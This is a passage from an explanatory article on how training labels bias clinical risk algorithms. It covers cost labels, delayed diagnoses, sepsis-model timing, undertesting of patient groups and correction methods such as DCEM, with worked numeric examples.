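|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, although the three models performed about equally well by ordinary measures. The model trained on illness is worse at finding the most expensive patients, since its top group accounts for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. But care management is mainly meant to prevent emergencies, and the illness model did almost as well as the cost model on avoidable costs.

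### Doctors corrected very little of it

The algorithm only advised doctors, who made the final choice with the patient's records in front of them. Obermeyer and colleagues found from enrolment data that the doctors' choices raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had drawn names at random from patients with the same scores, keeping the number enrolled at each score the same, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

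The programme enrolled only about 1,300 patients, counting each year separately, so the gap between 19.2% and 18.3% amounts to a dozen people and was not statistically significant in the team's own test. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw would have produced. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.4% for a random draw and 6.4% if patients had been chosen by predicted health at each score.

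These figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance coverage had been continuous. Some doctors may have made good choices that these rules overrode. But the full process, including the doctors' decisions, left the algorithm's disparity almost intact, so a vendor's assurance that a clinician always makes the final decision is weak evidence that the decisions are fair.

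### What happened to such algorithms afterwards

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it using its own national data on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's data and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

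The day after the paper appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). In the letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators named the product as Impact Pro and called its results unlawful in New York, whether or not anyone had intended them. More than four years later, in a statement to a Senate committee, US Senator Wyden (2024) identified the developer as UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum and said the flaw had reached general use because "there was nobody watching".

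When the paper was published, the manufacturer was planning to use a better label in a future version. A hospital that uses such a score today should therefore ask which label its installed version was trained to predict, rather than assume the publicity led to a fix. Vendors also had a reason to keep predicting cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a vendor that switched to predicting illness would have dropped in the ranking.

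Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, applied the 2019 paper's definition of bias to two of its models on Medicare data and reported no indication of racial bias. Those models use diagnoses instead of past spending, which may be why they did better. But this kind of test is convincing only if its measure of sickness is independent of the score's inputs. If doctors underdiagnose a group, a score based on diagnoses will rate its members as healthier than they are, and a test that measures sickness by counting diagnoses will miss the error.

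Some developers have moved away from predicting total cost. The Davis health system's score, for example, predicts hospital stays and emergency visits, which is close to the avoidable-cost label in the experiment. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) describes the potential for bias as a growing concern, and the academy's data science committee is still examining how actuaries should assess it.

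### The patient diagnosed on the third visit

A label can be right about the illness but wrong about when it began. Developers of triage models usually give each visit one row of training data, and the simplest label is whether that visit ended with the diagnosis. Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives on 1 March with dizziness and a headache, and a doctor diagnoses migraine and sends him home. On 8 March he comes back unsteady on his feet, and another doctor blames his inner ear. On 20 March he can't lift his left arm, and a scan shows that he has had several small strokes.

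His three visits become three rows of training data. The first row pairs dizziness and headache with "no stroke", and the second pairs unsteadiness with "no stroke". Only the third, with the weak arm, has a positive label. A model trained on rows like these will predict a stroke when the patient has a weak arm, a sign triage nurses already recognise, and will count the earlier symptoms as evidence against one.

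Missed diagnoses are hard to see in totals. Suppose 10,000 people a year come to a hospital with dizziness for the first time, and 100 of them are having a stroke. Doctors recognise 40 of the strokes at the first visit, 30 at the second and 30 at the third. The hospital eventually records all 100, so an auditor who counts strokes finds none missing. But 90 of those patients' 190 visits are labelled healthy in the training data. At the first visit, when treatment would do most good, the true risk of stroke is 1%, but the model learns 0.4%.

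If one group waits longer for the right diagnosis, more of its labels are wrong. Suppose doctors initially send home 28 of every 100 Black patients with a stroke and 16 of every 100 other patients, as the Florida rates suggest, and everyone sent home gets the right diagnosis on a second visit. The 100 Black patients make 128 visits, and 22% of those visits have the wrong label. The 100 other patients make 116 visits, and 14% have the wrong label. Both groups still have 100 recorded strokes, so a comparison of stroke rates by race would show no difference.

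The remedy is to correct the labels of earlier visits, as Philip and Ozkaya did for strokes in Florida. A developer chooses a time window and labels every visit with relevant symptoms as positive if a confirmed diagnosis follows within that window. Like a look-back study, this method misses illnesses that nobody ever diagnoses.

A window of 14 days before 20 March would correct the label on the man's 8 March visit but leave his 1 March visit labelled healthy. A window of 30 days would correct both, but it would also relabel more unrelated visits. Any fixed window corrects labels better after short delays than after long ones, so the patients who waited longest keep the most wrong labels. An auditor can ask the developer for the window's length and compare it with the time each group usually waits between first symptoms and diagnosis.

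### Sepsis models and the moment of suspicion

The timing of risk scores can also make a sepsis model look much better than it is. Sepsis is organ failure in response to infection, and an alert is useful if it reaches staff before they suspect the illness. Many hospitals use a model from Epic, an electronic records supplier, that recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour. If an evaluation includes scores from after doctors have started treatment, the model's measured accuracy will partly reflect what the doctors already suspected, because the model uses their orders as inputs.

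Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that tissues lack oxygen) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The team took each patient's highest score up to each of three different moments.

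The model's AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and 0.47, no better than guessing, using only scores from before the first of those orders. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis patients at some point in their stay but only 20% before staff had acted.

Some of this decline occurs because a hospital knows less about a patient early on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before the first order. So perhaps nine of the Epic model's fifteen lost points came from having less data, and the other six from its reliance on inputs that reflect clinicians' own actions, such as antibiotics.

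The first version of the model also performed poorly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments during 2023. It reports that this version caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. It did better than the old version at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where the old version was running silently. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When it warned correctly, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Following Epic's advice, the evaluation left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour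 and had no blood count yet. They made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and some were probably among the most urgent.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC did not fall when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. A summary measure of precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis) rose under the lactate restriction, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues found little decline before lactate orders, possibly because hospitals differ in how early they order the test.

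A model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores the evaluator counts. A patient who stays a week receives hundreds of scores, and the usual method keeps only the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this with judging every score separately, using 31,951 hospital stays and the second version of the Epic model. The AUC was 0.86 when they kept only the highest score and 0.62 when they judged every score. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the current score.

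### Sepsis labels also depend on suspicion

Using only scores from before the first order removes the clinicians' knowledge from the inputs, but not from the label. Most of these evaluations use the Sepsis-3 definition. In the form that hospitals can compute from records, it requires organ dysfunction and suspected infection, and a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture of body fluid and gave antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis but nobody suspects it, the label is "no sepsis", and the evaluation counts an alert for that patient as a false alarm.

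This affects the patients who matter most in an audit of dismissal. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 135,163 encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and the Sepsis-3 label marked 374 of them (0.3%) as sepsis. The true rate is surely low among people well enough to leave, but we can't tell from the data how many cases the label missed, since patients dismissed with a viral illness seldom get a culture.

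Different definitions of sepsis also identify different patients. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same encounters and counted 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by a definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, and 2,366 by one they adapted from Medicare's quality rules. The model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital that sees only the 0.94 learns little about the model without knowing which definition produced it.

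Even the direction of a racial difference in sepsis rates can change between datasets. In Kamran and colleagues' data from Michigan, sepsis occurred in 6.2% of Black patients' stays and 4.7% of White patients'. In Wong and colleagues' later data from the same institution, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The definition of sepsis alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because all three of Dutta and colleagues' definitions gave lower rates for Black patients. The later study also included people who came to the emergency department and went home, and the two studies cover different years. An auditor who tests whether a sepsis model is equally accurate for both groups relies on one of these sets of labels to decide who was ill.

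The label's timing is also off. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes drawn from eight real sepsis cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigns. A model can therefore flag sepsis several hours before the labelled onset and still be no earlier than a good doctor. One weakness of the survey is that clinicians reading a vignette in a study about sepsis are more alert to it than those on a busy ward.

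### Choosing a better label

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix label bias by changing the data they give the algorithm, without new statistical methods. This requires understanding the illness well enough to find a better outcome in the records, and every candidate outcome has drawbacks.

Predicting illness directly, as in their third model, needs clinical records as well as insurance claims. The label then depends on clinicians' diagnoses instead of payers' spending, so a patient with undiagnosed diabetes is recorded as having one chronic condition fewer. Measurements such as blood pressure or HbA1c avoid some of this problem, but only for patients who attend often enough for staff to take them. Emergency visits and hospital stays are easier to count and closer to what a care programme is meant to prevent. However, these counts miss people who stay away from hospitals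 and include people who go to an emergency department because they have no regular doctor.

A combined index like the manufacturer's keeps some of the accuracy on cost. The chosen weights determine how many ill patients with low spending reach the top group, so the auditor should ask what the weights are. For an illness that doctors can confirm later, the best available choice is probably to correct the labels of earlier visits using diagnoses made within a set window. This requires records linked across hospitals, and the developer must wait for the window to close before using the latest visits.

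Another option is to keep the label but train only on people with no recorded unmet need for care. *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over to predict how often each would use health care. Of respondents from the Scheduled Castes, one of India's historically disadvantaged groups, 14.1% had an unmet need for care, against 6.2% of those outside the disadvantaged categories. A model trained on everyone would underestimate how many visits these people need. Lee and colleagues trained a second model only on the 51,277 respondents with no recorded unmet need and applied it to the whole sample.

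The second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits and 9.6% more hospital admissions. Among the poorer two-fifths of households, it predicted 28.2% more admissions, compared with 1.2% more among the rest. Not all of the increase is a correction, because people without unmet need differ from the others in wealth, region and health. When Lee and colleagues removed the unmet-need question from the model's inputs, the increases shrank to 6.3% for outpatient visits and 6.9% for admissions. The selected group also faced barriers to care, since its poorest fifth made 2.0 outpatient visits a year and its richest fifth 3.1. The method excludes the people whose needs the model is supposed to learn, and it relies on people to recognise and report their unmet needs.

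For an alert such as the sepsis model, the developer can remove clinicians' orders from the inputs and evaluate only the scores produced before the first order. This will usually lower the published accuracy. It may also make the model worse at ranking patients whom somebody already suspects are ill, because a doctor's suspicion is good evidence of illness.

Since no label is right for every purpose, the most informative step is to train the same model on two or three labels and compare how each version ranks patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Vendors seldom let a hospital do this. However, the team found the problem with the cost label without retraining, by comparing existing scores with chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar at each level of predicted risk. A hospital can do the same with its own patients if they have been tested.

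## Finding the patients who were never tested

An auditor can compare a score with blood pressure or blood sugar only for patients who had those measurements taken. For many illnesses, the records contain a true answer only for the patients a clinician chose to test. Researchers call these answers selective labels. The woman with the narrowed artery has no test result, so the training table lists her as healthy. An auditor needs to know how many patients are in her position, and whether one group has more of them than another.

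Hospital data alone can't show how many untested people are ill, but a research project that tests everyone can. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used UK Biobank, a British health study that took blood from participants at enrolment whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. They followed 186,449 participants through their ordinary medical records. Of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes diagnosis or treatment. The share was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

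Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since a doctor can reasonably decide that a borderline result needs no code. A single blood sample can also catch a temporary dip in kidney function. Even so, only 37% of patients with an abnormal kidney result in a later test at their own practice had a diagnosis within a year.

Jeong and colleagues tested how this affects a model by training one version on recorded diagnoses and another on the enrolment blood results, using the same features. They compared the tenth of undiagnosed people whom each version ranked highest. The top tenth from the version trained on recorded diagnoses included 26% fewer people with diabetic blood sugar, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia. For anaemia, the shortfall grew to 48% when they counted only clearly low results, so borderline cases don't explain it.

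### Testing rates and testing at equal risk

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes disparate censorship from undertesting. Disparate censorship is a difference between groups in the share of patients tested, whatever their risk. For groups 0 and 1, with t meaning that a patient was tested, the definition is P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t). "Censorship" is used in the statistical sense of an outcome not being observed.

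Undertesting compares patients who have the same risk, r, of the illness. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0.

The formula adds up the gaps between the two groups' chances of being tested at each level of risk, counting only the levels where group 0's chance is higher. Extra tests for low-risk patients in group 1 therefore can't cancel out missing tests for high-risk patients in that group.

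Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose doctors test 80% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients, whatever their age. If 400 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones are at high risk, doctors will test 38% of the older patients and 17% of the younger. This difference is disparate censorship, but neither age group is undertested compared with patients at the same risk in the other.

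Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women are at high risk. Doctors test 80% of the high-risk men, 45% of the high-risk women and 10% of everyone else. They test 240 men and 240 women, so a report on testing rates by sex would show no difference, even though 220 high-risk women went without a test.

Undertesting makes the labels wrong only if some untested patients are ill. If doctors skip only tests that would have come back negative, the records are still correct. An auditor therefore needs to estimate patients' risk as well as count tests.

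### A model that learns who gets tested

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, come to a hospital with the same complaint, and 100 patients in each group are ill. Doctors test 80 of the ill patients in A but only 50 in B, where most patients speak another language and interpreters are scarce. The test is perfectly accurate, and the developers of a triage model label every untested patient as healthy. They leave group membership out of the model but include preferred language, which distinguishes the two groups. The other features don't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

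The records show 80 ill patients in A and 50 in B, so the model learns a risk of 8% for A and 5% for B. The true risk is 10% in both. If the hospital recommends a test at a predicted risk of 6% or more, it will recommend one for everybody in A and nobody in B.

As with the 1,000 women, where doctors missed half the cases of heart disease, the model will look perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels, at both 8% and 5%. The AUC is also misleading, because it is 0.56 when measured against the records, where language predicts who has a diagnosis, but 0.50, no better than guessing, when measured against true illness. More data won't help, since ten times as many patients would give the same 8% and 5% with more confidence.

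If the developers removed language and no other feature revealed the group, the model would give everyone a risk of 6.5%. That estimate would still be too low, but equally so for both groups. In practice, the postcode, the clinic or the length of the medical history often reveals much of what the developers removed.

### When the ranking survives

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out when missing tests lead a model to rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. Their first measure is the difference in AUC between groups A and B, where each AUC compares ill and well patients from the same group. Their second compares how often an ill patient from A ranks above a well patient from B with how often an ill patient from B ranks above a well patient from A.

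The language example shows why an auditor needs the comparison across groups. Everyone within a group has the same score, so both AUCs are 0.5, and a hospital that reports only the AUC for each group would find no disparity. But every patient from A ranks above every patient from B, even when the patient from A is well and the patient from B is ill.

If the groups have the same features, and those features carry the same risk in both, doctors' undertesting of one group doesn't create a gap in ranking. The model can't distinguish the groups, so it spreads the error over everyone. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens consider this case unlikely in practice.

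When groups differ in their features but patients with the same features have the same risk in either group, undertesting the lower-risk group leaves the ranking intact. Doctors miss illness mostly among patients with low scores, so the share of patients with a recorded illness still rises with true risk. If doctors undertest the higher-risk group, many of the patients with high scores have no recorded illness, and the ranking may no longer follow true risk.

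In the remaining case, the same features mean different risks for different groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men. The ranking still holds if the doctors' boundary for testing is "parallel" to the true boundary between ill and well, meaning that doctors give each symptom its proper weight for that group, even if they demand more symptoms in total. They will then miss the least obvious cases first. But if they judge women by the symptoms typical of men, they will miss some of the clearest cases.

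Both results depend on the assumption that the features determine exactly who is ill, which is never true of a triage record. In the example, where the features carry no information about illness, undertesting B was enough to put every patient in B below every patient in A, although the groups were at equal risk. The results also concern only ranking, and a model can rank patients correctly and still put a whole group below the threshold for a test.

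Chang, Sjoding and Wiens ran a simulation with ten features, and the results matched the theory's predictions. Gaps in ranking widened as they raised the threshold for testing the higher-risk group. When they raised it for the lower-risk group, the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even when the simulated doctors missed nearly all of that group's illness. The gaps also widened as the relationship between features and illness differed more between the groups.

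An auditor can use ordinary statistical tests to check whether the features differ between groups. It is much harder to tell whether the same symptoms mean a different risk between groups, because testing has distorted the labels needed to answer that question. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens suggest relying on clinical knowledge to judge the difference in risk.

### Testing gaps in hospital records

The same paper examined MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that many developers use to train models. It covers 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors were significantly less likely to order each of six tests for Black patients, including blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This difference in testing is disparate censorship. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens acknowledge that it does not prove undertesting,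 because they did not adjust for how ill the patients were.

Part of the same team followed this up with a matched comparison, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau et al., 2024), which drew on 336,824 emergency visits to the Boston hospital and 541,310 to the University of Michigan's. In Boston, doctors ordered a blood count at 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients' median age was nine years higher, and nurses had given them more urgent scores.

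The researchers then paired each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. The gap in blood count testing shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Blood cultures were done for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. The gap in tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, reversed, with 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients tested. Michigan's results were similar.

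Most of the raw difference therefore came from age, complaint and the other matched factors. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues say the remaining difference could be undertesting of one group or overtesting of the other. Matching on the triage score is questionable because nurses may underestimate how ill Black patients are, but the results hardly changed when the score was left out. The matching also excluded nearly half of the Black patients' visits in Boston because there was no White patient with exactly the same details to pair them with.

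The gap in cultures is much smaller than the one in the invented example. If doctors missed infections in proportion to the missing cultures, the recorded rate for Black patients would be about 8% too low, compared with 50% for group B. But an average over all visits can hide a much larger gap among the patients most at risk. The gap in stroke testing in Florida was about three times as large as the gap in cultures.

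Gaps in diagnosis can also run in an unexpected direction. Among UK Biobank participants with undiagnosed anaemia, Jeong and colleagues found that non-white people were 14 percentage points more likely than white people to be diagnosed or treated within five years. People in the most deprived areas were also more likely to be diagnosed or treated than those in the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain either result. A model trained on those diagnoses would underestimate anaemia most in white and well-off people.

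### Estimating the bar for a test

If doctors demand stronger signs of illness before they test one group, a larger share of that group's tests should come back positive. An auditor can easily compare these shares, but they can mislead. A group with many obvious cases will have a high share of positive tests even if doctors use the same threshold for everyone.

A threshold test uses the share of patients tested and the share of positive results to estimate the level of risk at which doctors order a test. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a series of decisions, in which doctors send emergency patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. The data show whether admitted patients died, but not whether patients sent home did. The model assumes that each doctor's estimate of a patient's risk varies around the risk predicted from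 the records, because the doctor can see things the records leave out, such as slurred speech. It also assumes that the doctor admits the patient if the estimate is above a certain level.

Sadhuka and colleagues fitted the model to 229,898 emergency visits by women and 195,189 by men in MIMIC-IV. They estimated that doctors admitted women to intensive care once their risk of death reached 5.1%, and men at 4.5%. For any hospital admission, the thresholds were 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men. The raw data on intensive care are consistent with a higher threshold for women. Doctors sent 5.7% of women and 8.0% of men there, and 13.1% of those women died, compared with 12.4% of the men. The evidence on hospital admission is weaker because a slightly smaller share of women than men died on the wards (0.5% against 0.6%), so the estimate depends more on the model's assumptions.

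The researchers stress that the differences are small and may not be due to bias. For instance, women might arrive more often when intensive care is full. Nobody can check the method's estimates for patients who went home, but in simulated data, where the truth is known, its predictions were better calibrated than those of a model that counted the unseen patients as survivors, with an average error of 0.04 compared with 0.17.

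### When the bias reverses

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. Its main example is a police force that searches one group too readily, but it extends the argument to employers who hire too few people from a group, a case that resembles doctors who test too few.

Suppose a developer trains a model only on tested patients. For patients with features x in group r, the model learns

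E[Y | x, r, tested] = μ(x, r) + E[U | x, r, U ≥ T].

Here Y is the illness and μ(x, r) is the true risk of patients with those features. U is the amount by which a doctor's unrecorded observations, such as grey skin or sweating, raise or lower an individual's risk. T is how high U must be before the doctor orders a test. If doctors set a higher T for group B, only the patients in B with the most alarming signs get a test. Their average U is higher, so the model overestimates B's risk by more than A's. It then favours B for testing, and does so more strongly the more biased the doctors were.

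Suppose doctors test 320 patients in group A and find 80 of the 100 who are ill, and test 150 in group B and find 50 of the 100.

| What the model predicts | Training patients | Risk or score for A | Risk or score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, with untested patients labelled healthy | Everyone | 8% | 5% |
| The doctor's decision to test | Everyone | 32% | 15% |
| The test result | Tested patients only | 25% | 33% |

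The same doctors and patients produce a model that neglects B or one that favours it, depending on how the developer handles untested patients. Rambachan and Roth prove in general that a model inherits the bias if its developer labels untested cases as negative or trains it to predict the human decision. An auditor should therefore ask the developer early on what happened to the untested patients in the training data.

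The bias reverses only if the developer trains only on patients with a test result, the doctors use unrecorded information, and their bias consists of setting a different threshold for testing each group. The doctors must also be equally good at judging who is more likely to be ill in both groups, apart from random error. If a shortage of interpreters cuts the number of tests in B regardless of how ill patients look, doctors might test 200 patients there to find the 50 who are ill, and the model would learn a 25% risk for both groups. If doctors misread the symptoms of patients in B, they might test 250 to find the same 50. The model would then learn a 20% risk for B and inherit the doctors' bias.

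Leaving group membership out of the model changes nothing if other features reveal the group completely. If they reveal it only partly, the direction is harder to predict, and Rambachan and Roth show that the doctors' bias can shift the predictions for the other group more.

They tested the argument on New York police records of pedestrian stops from 2008 to 2013. By treating some searches as if they had never happened, they created versions of the data with increasing bias against Black pedestrians. As the bias grew, a model trained on the results of searches put fewer Black pedestrians in the half it rated riskier, while models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as innocent, put more of them there. The experiment used real features but artificial bias, so it confirms the mathematics without showing how often real decision-makers behave this way.

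### Training only on tested patients

A model trained only on tested patients may favour an undertested group and still be inaccurate. In the table, it predicts risks of 25% and 33% when the true risk is 10% for both groups. At a threshold of 6%, the hospital would test everyone. The model can also rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

Suppose a model uses only electrocardiograms. Among 1,000 patients with a normal tracing, 50 have a heart problem that doesn't show on it. Doctors test 100 of these patients based on their symptoms, including 45 of the 50 with a heart problem. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal tracing, and 250 of them have a heart problem. Doctors test 800 of these patients and find 210 of the 250.

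Among tested patients, 45% of those with a normal tracing are ill, compared with 26% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained on them therefore assigns a higher risk to patients with a normal tracing. Among untested patients, the true rates of illness are 0.6% for a normal tracing and 20% for an abnormal one, so the model would direct the hospital to the wrong people.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real data. They took three large models already trained on electrocardiograms and trained them further to predict who would get a stent or bypass, using emergency patients who had undergone catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. Among 65,854 visits with neither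 a catheterization nor a stress test, their AUCs for a major cardiac event within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

Some of the untested patients were probably too frail for the procedure, and their deaths would count against the models even if no doctor had missed a heart attack. But an experiment by Schubert and colleagues supports their explanation. They trained models on patients at a Chinese hospital, all of whom had had their heart arteries imaged, and changed only the diagnosis that each model predicted. A complete blockage of an artery usually shows on an electrocardiogram, and the model trained to predict it had an AUC of 0.709 among the untested American patients. Unstable angina, in which the heart muscle lacks blood but has not yet died, often doesn't show, and the model trained to predict it had an AUC of 0.310. A model trained to predict both conditions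 and other heart attacks had an AUC of 0.517.

Training only on tested patients can work if the illness is visible in the model's inputs. In simulations, neither selective testing nor invisible illness caused a reversal on its own. When testing was strongly selective, the reversal appeared once about 35–40% of cases were invisible in the inputs. Giving more weight to the tested patients who most resembled untested ones did not prevent it, because resemblance was measured only on the model's inputs. Weights that also used information only the doctors had did prevent it, but hospitals have no record of that information.

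Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart model was also trained on tested patients, but it still identified untested patients at high risk, probably because its inputs included more of what the doctors knew. Before accepting a model trained only on tested patients, an auditor should ask how well it performs on untested patients, using an outcome that can be measured without the test.

### Using only what staff know before any test

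Another repair changes the inputs. Doctors order tests because they are worried, so a missing test is also informative. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) studied sepsis in the emergency department at Massachusetts General Hospital. In its training data, 51% of the patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of the patients with sepsis. A model can therefore score well by treating a missing lactate result as a sign of health. The paper describes an earlier sepsis model, with an AUC of at least 0.93, whose developers replaced every missing result with −9,999. Lower lactate is more reassuring, and −9,999 is far below any possible result.

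If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test, such a model shows low risk, and the doctor feels reassured and still orders no test. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". To avoid it, they built a model that uses only age, sex and vital signs, which nurses record for almost every patient at triage. Its AUC was 0.77 on patients held out of training, and 0.74 to 0.79 in later data from four hospitals.

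Adding three yes-or-no questions and a note of any major long-term illness raised the AUC to 0.83 on the held-out patients, and to between 0.78 and 0.83 at the four hospitals. At a low threshold, this version caught 79% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 67% of the other patients. Reviewers answered the questions from triage interview notes, so a busy nurse might answer them differently. Sepsis was also far more common in the samples than in an ordinary waiting room, so a hospital should expect a larger share of the alarms to be false.

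Prasad and colleagues found no significant bias by race, ethnicity or sex, but the Massachusetts General training sample contained only about 75 Black patients, too few to rule out a moderate difference. More importantly, the repair removes the doctors' suspicion only from the inputs. It remains in the label because this study's criteria for sepsis, like Sepsis-3, count only infections that clinicians suspected. If nurses record a patient's language or clinic at triage, a model that uses only triage data can still learn the 8% and 5% from the invented example.

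### Filling in the missing results

Developers can also estimate the results untested patients would have had. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), which has a preparatory stage followed by two alternating steps.

1. The developer trains a risk model on tested patients only. A separate model learns to predict each patient's chance of a test, t̂, from the features and the group. It then stays fixed.
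2. In the expectation step, every patient gets a provisional label, Q. For a tested patient, this is the real result. For an untested patient, it is the risk model's current estimate, such as 0.4, instead of a zero.
3. In the maximization step, the developer retrains the risk model on everybody, looking for the risk estimates ŷ that minimise L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂). L is the usual penalty for a mismatch between a label and a prediction, and ỹ is the label in the records, with untested patients counted as healthy.
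4. The algorithm returns to the expectation step with the new estimates, and repeats until they stop changing.

The first part of the formula keeps the estimates close to the provisional labels. The second part multiplies the risk of illness by the chance of a test, which gives the chance that the records show a positive result. Suppose an untested patient has an estimated risk of 40%. If doctors test 90% of similar patients, the predicted chance of a recorded illness is 36%, and the penalty for having no recorded illness is 0.45. If they test only 10%, the chance is 4% and the penalty is 0.04. The algorithm therefore lowers the estimates of untested patients much more in the groups that doctors test often, which offsets the advantage that frequent testing gave those groups in the records.

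Chang and Wiens tried DCEM on simulated patients whose true illness they knew. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and one group was tested twice as often as the other despite having half the illness rate. A model trained only on tested patients had the highest median AUC, 0.815, compared with 0.787 for DCEM and 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. In the worst case, however, DCEM's AUC was 0.768 and the tested-only model's was 0.623. DCEM also had the smallest median difference between the groups' ROC curves, 0.030, where zero means that a model catches the same share of ill patients in both groups at every rate of false alarms.

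They also used the records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, so the sepsis labels were fairly complete. They then hid some of the results according to invented testing policies. In the setting they highlight, DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels and better than every other correction method they tried. All of these scores are low for clinical use. Three other methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than DCEM's 0.105, although one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

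DCEM is not always the best choice. When doctors test most patients, training on the tested ones is enough, and when they test very few, every method leaves large gaps. The algorithm also learns nothing about patients whom doctors never test. Its main weakness is that it assumes the recorded features contain everything that influences both the test and the illness. The invented testing policies in the experiments satisfied that assumption, but real doctors may also respond to signs that go unrecorded, such as a patient's grey skin. Unrecorded observations like these caused the reversals in Schubert and colleagues' heart models. An auditor who finds DCEM or a similar method in a vendor's documents should ask what the doctors could see that was missing from the model's data.

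### Testing some patients whatever the suspicion

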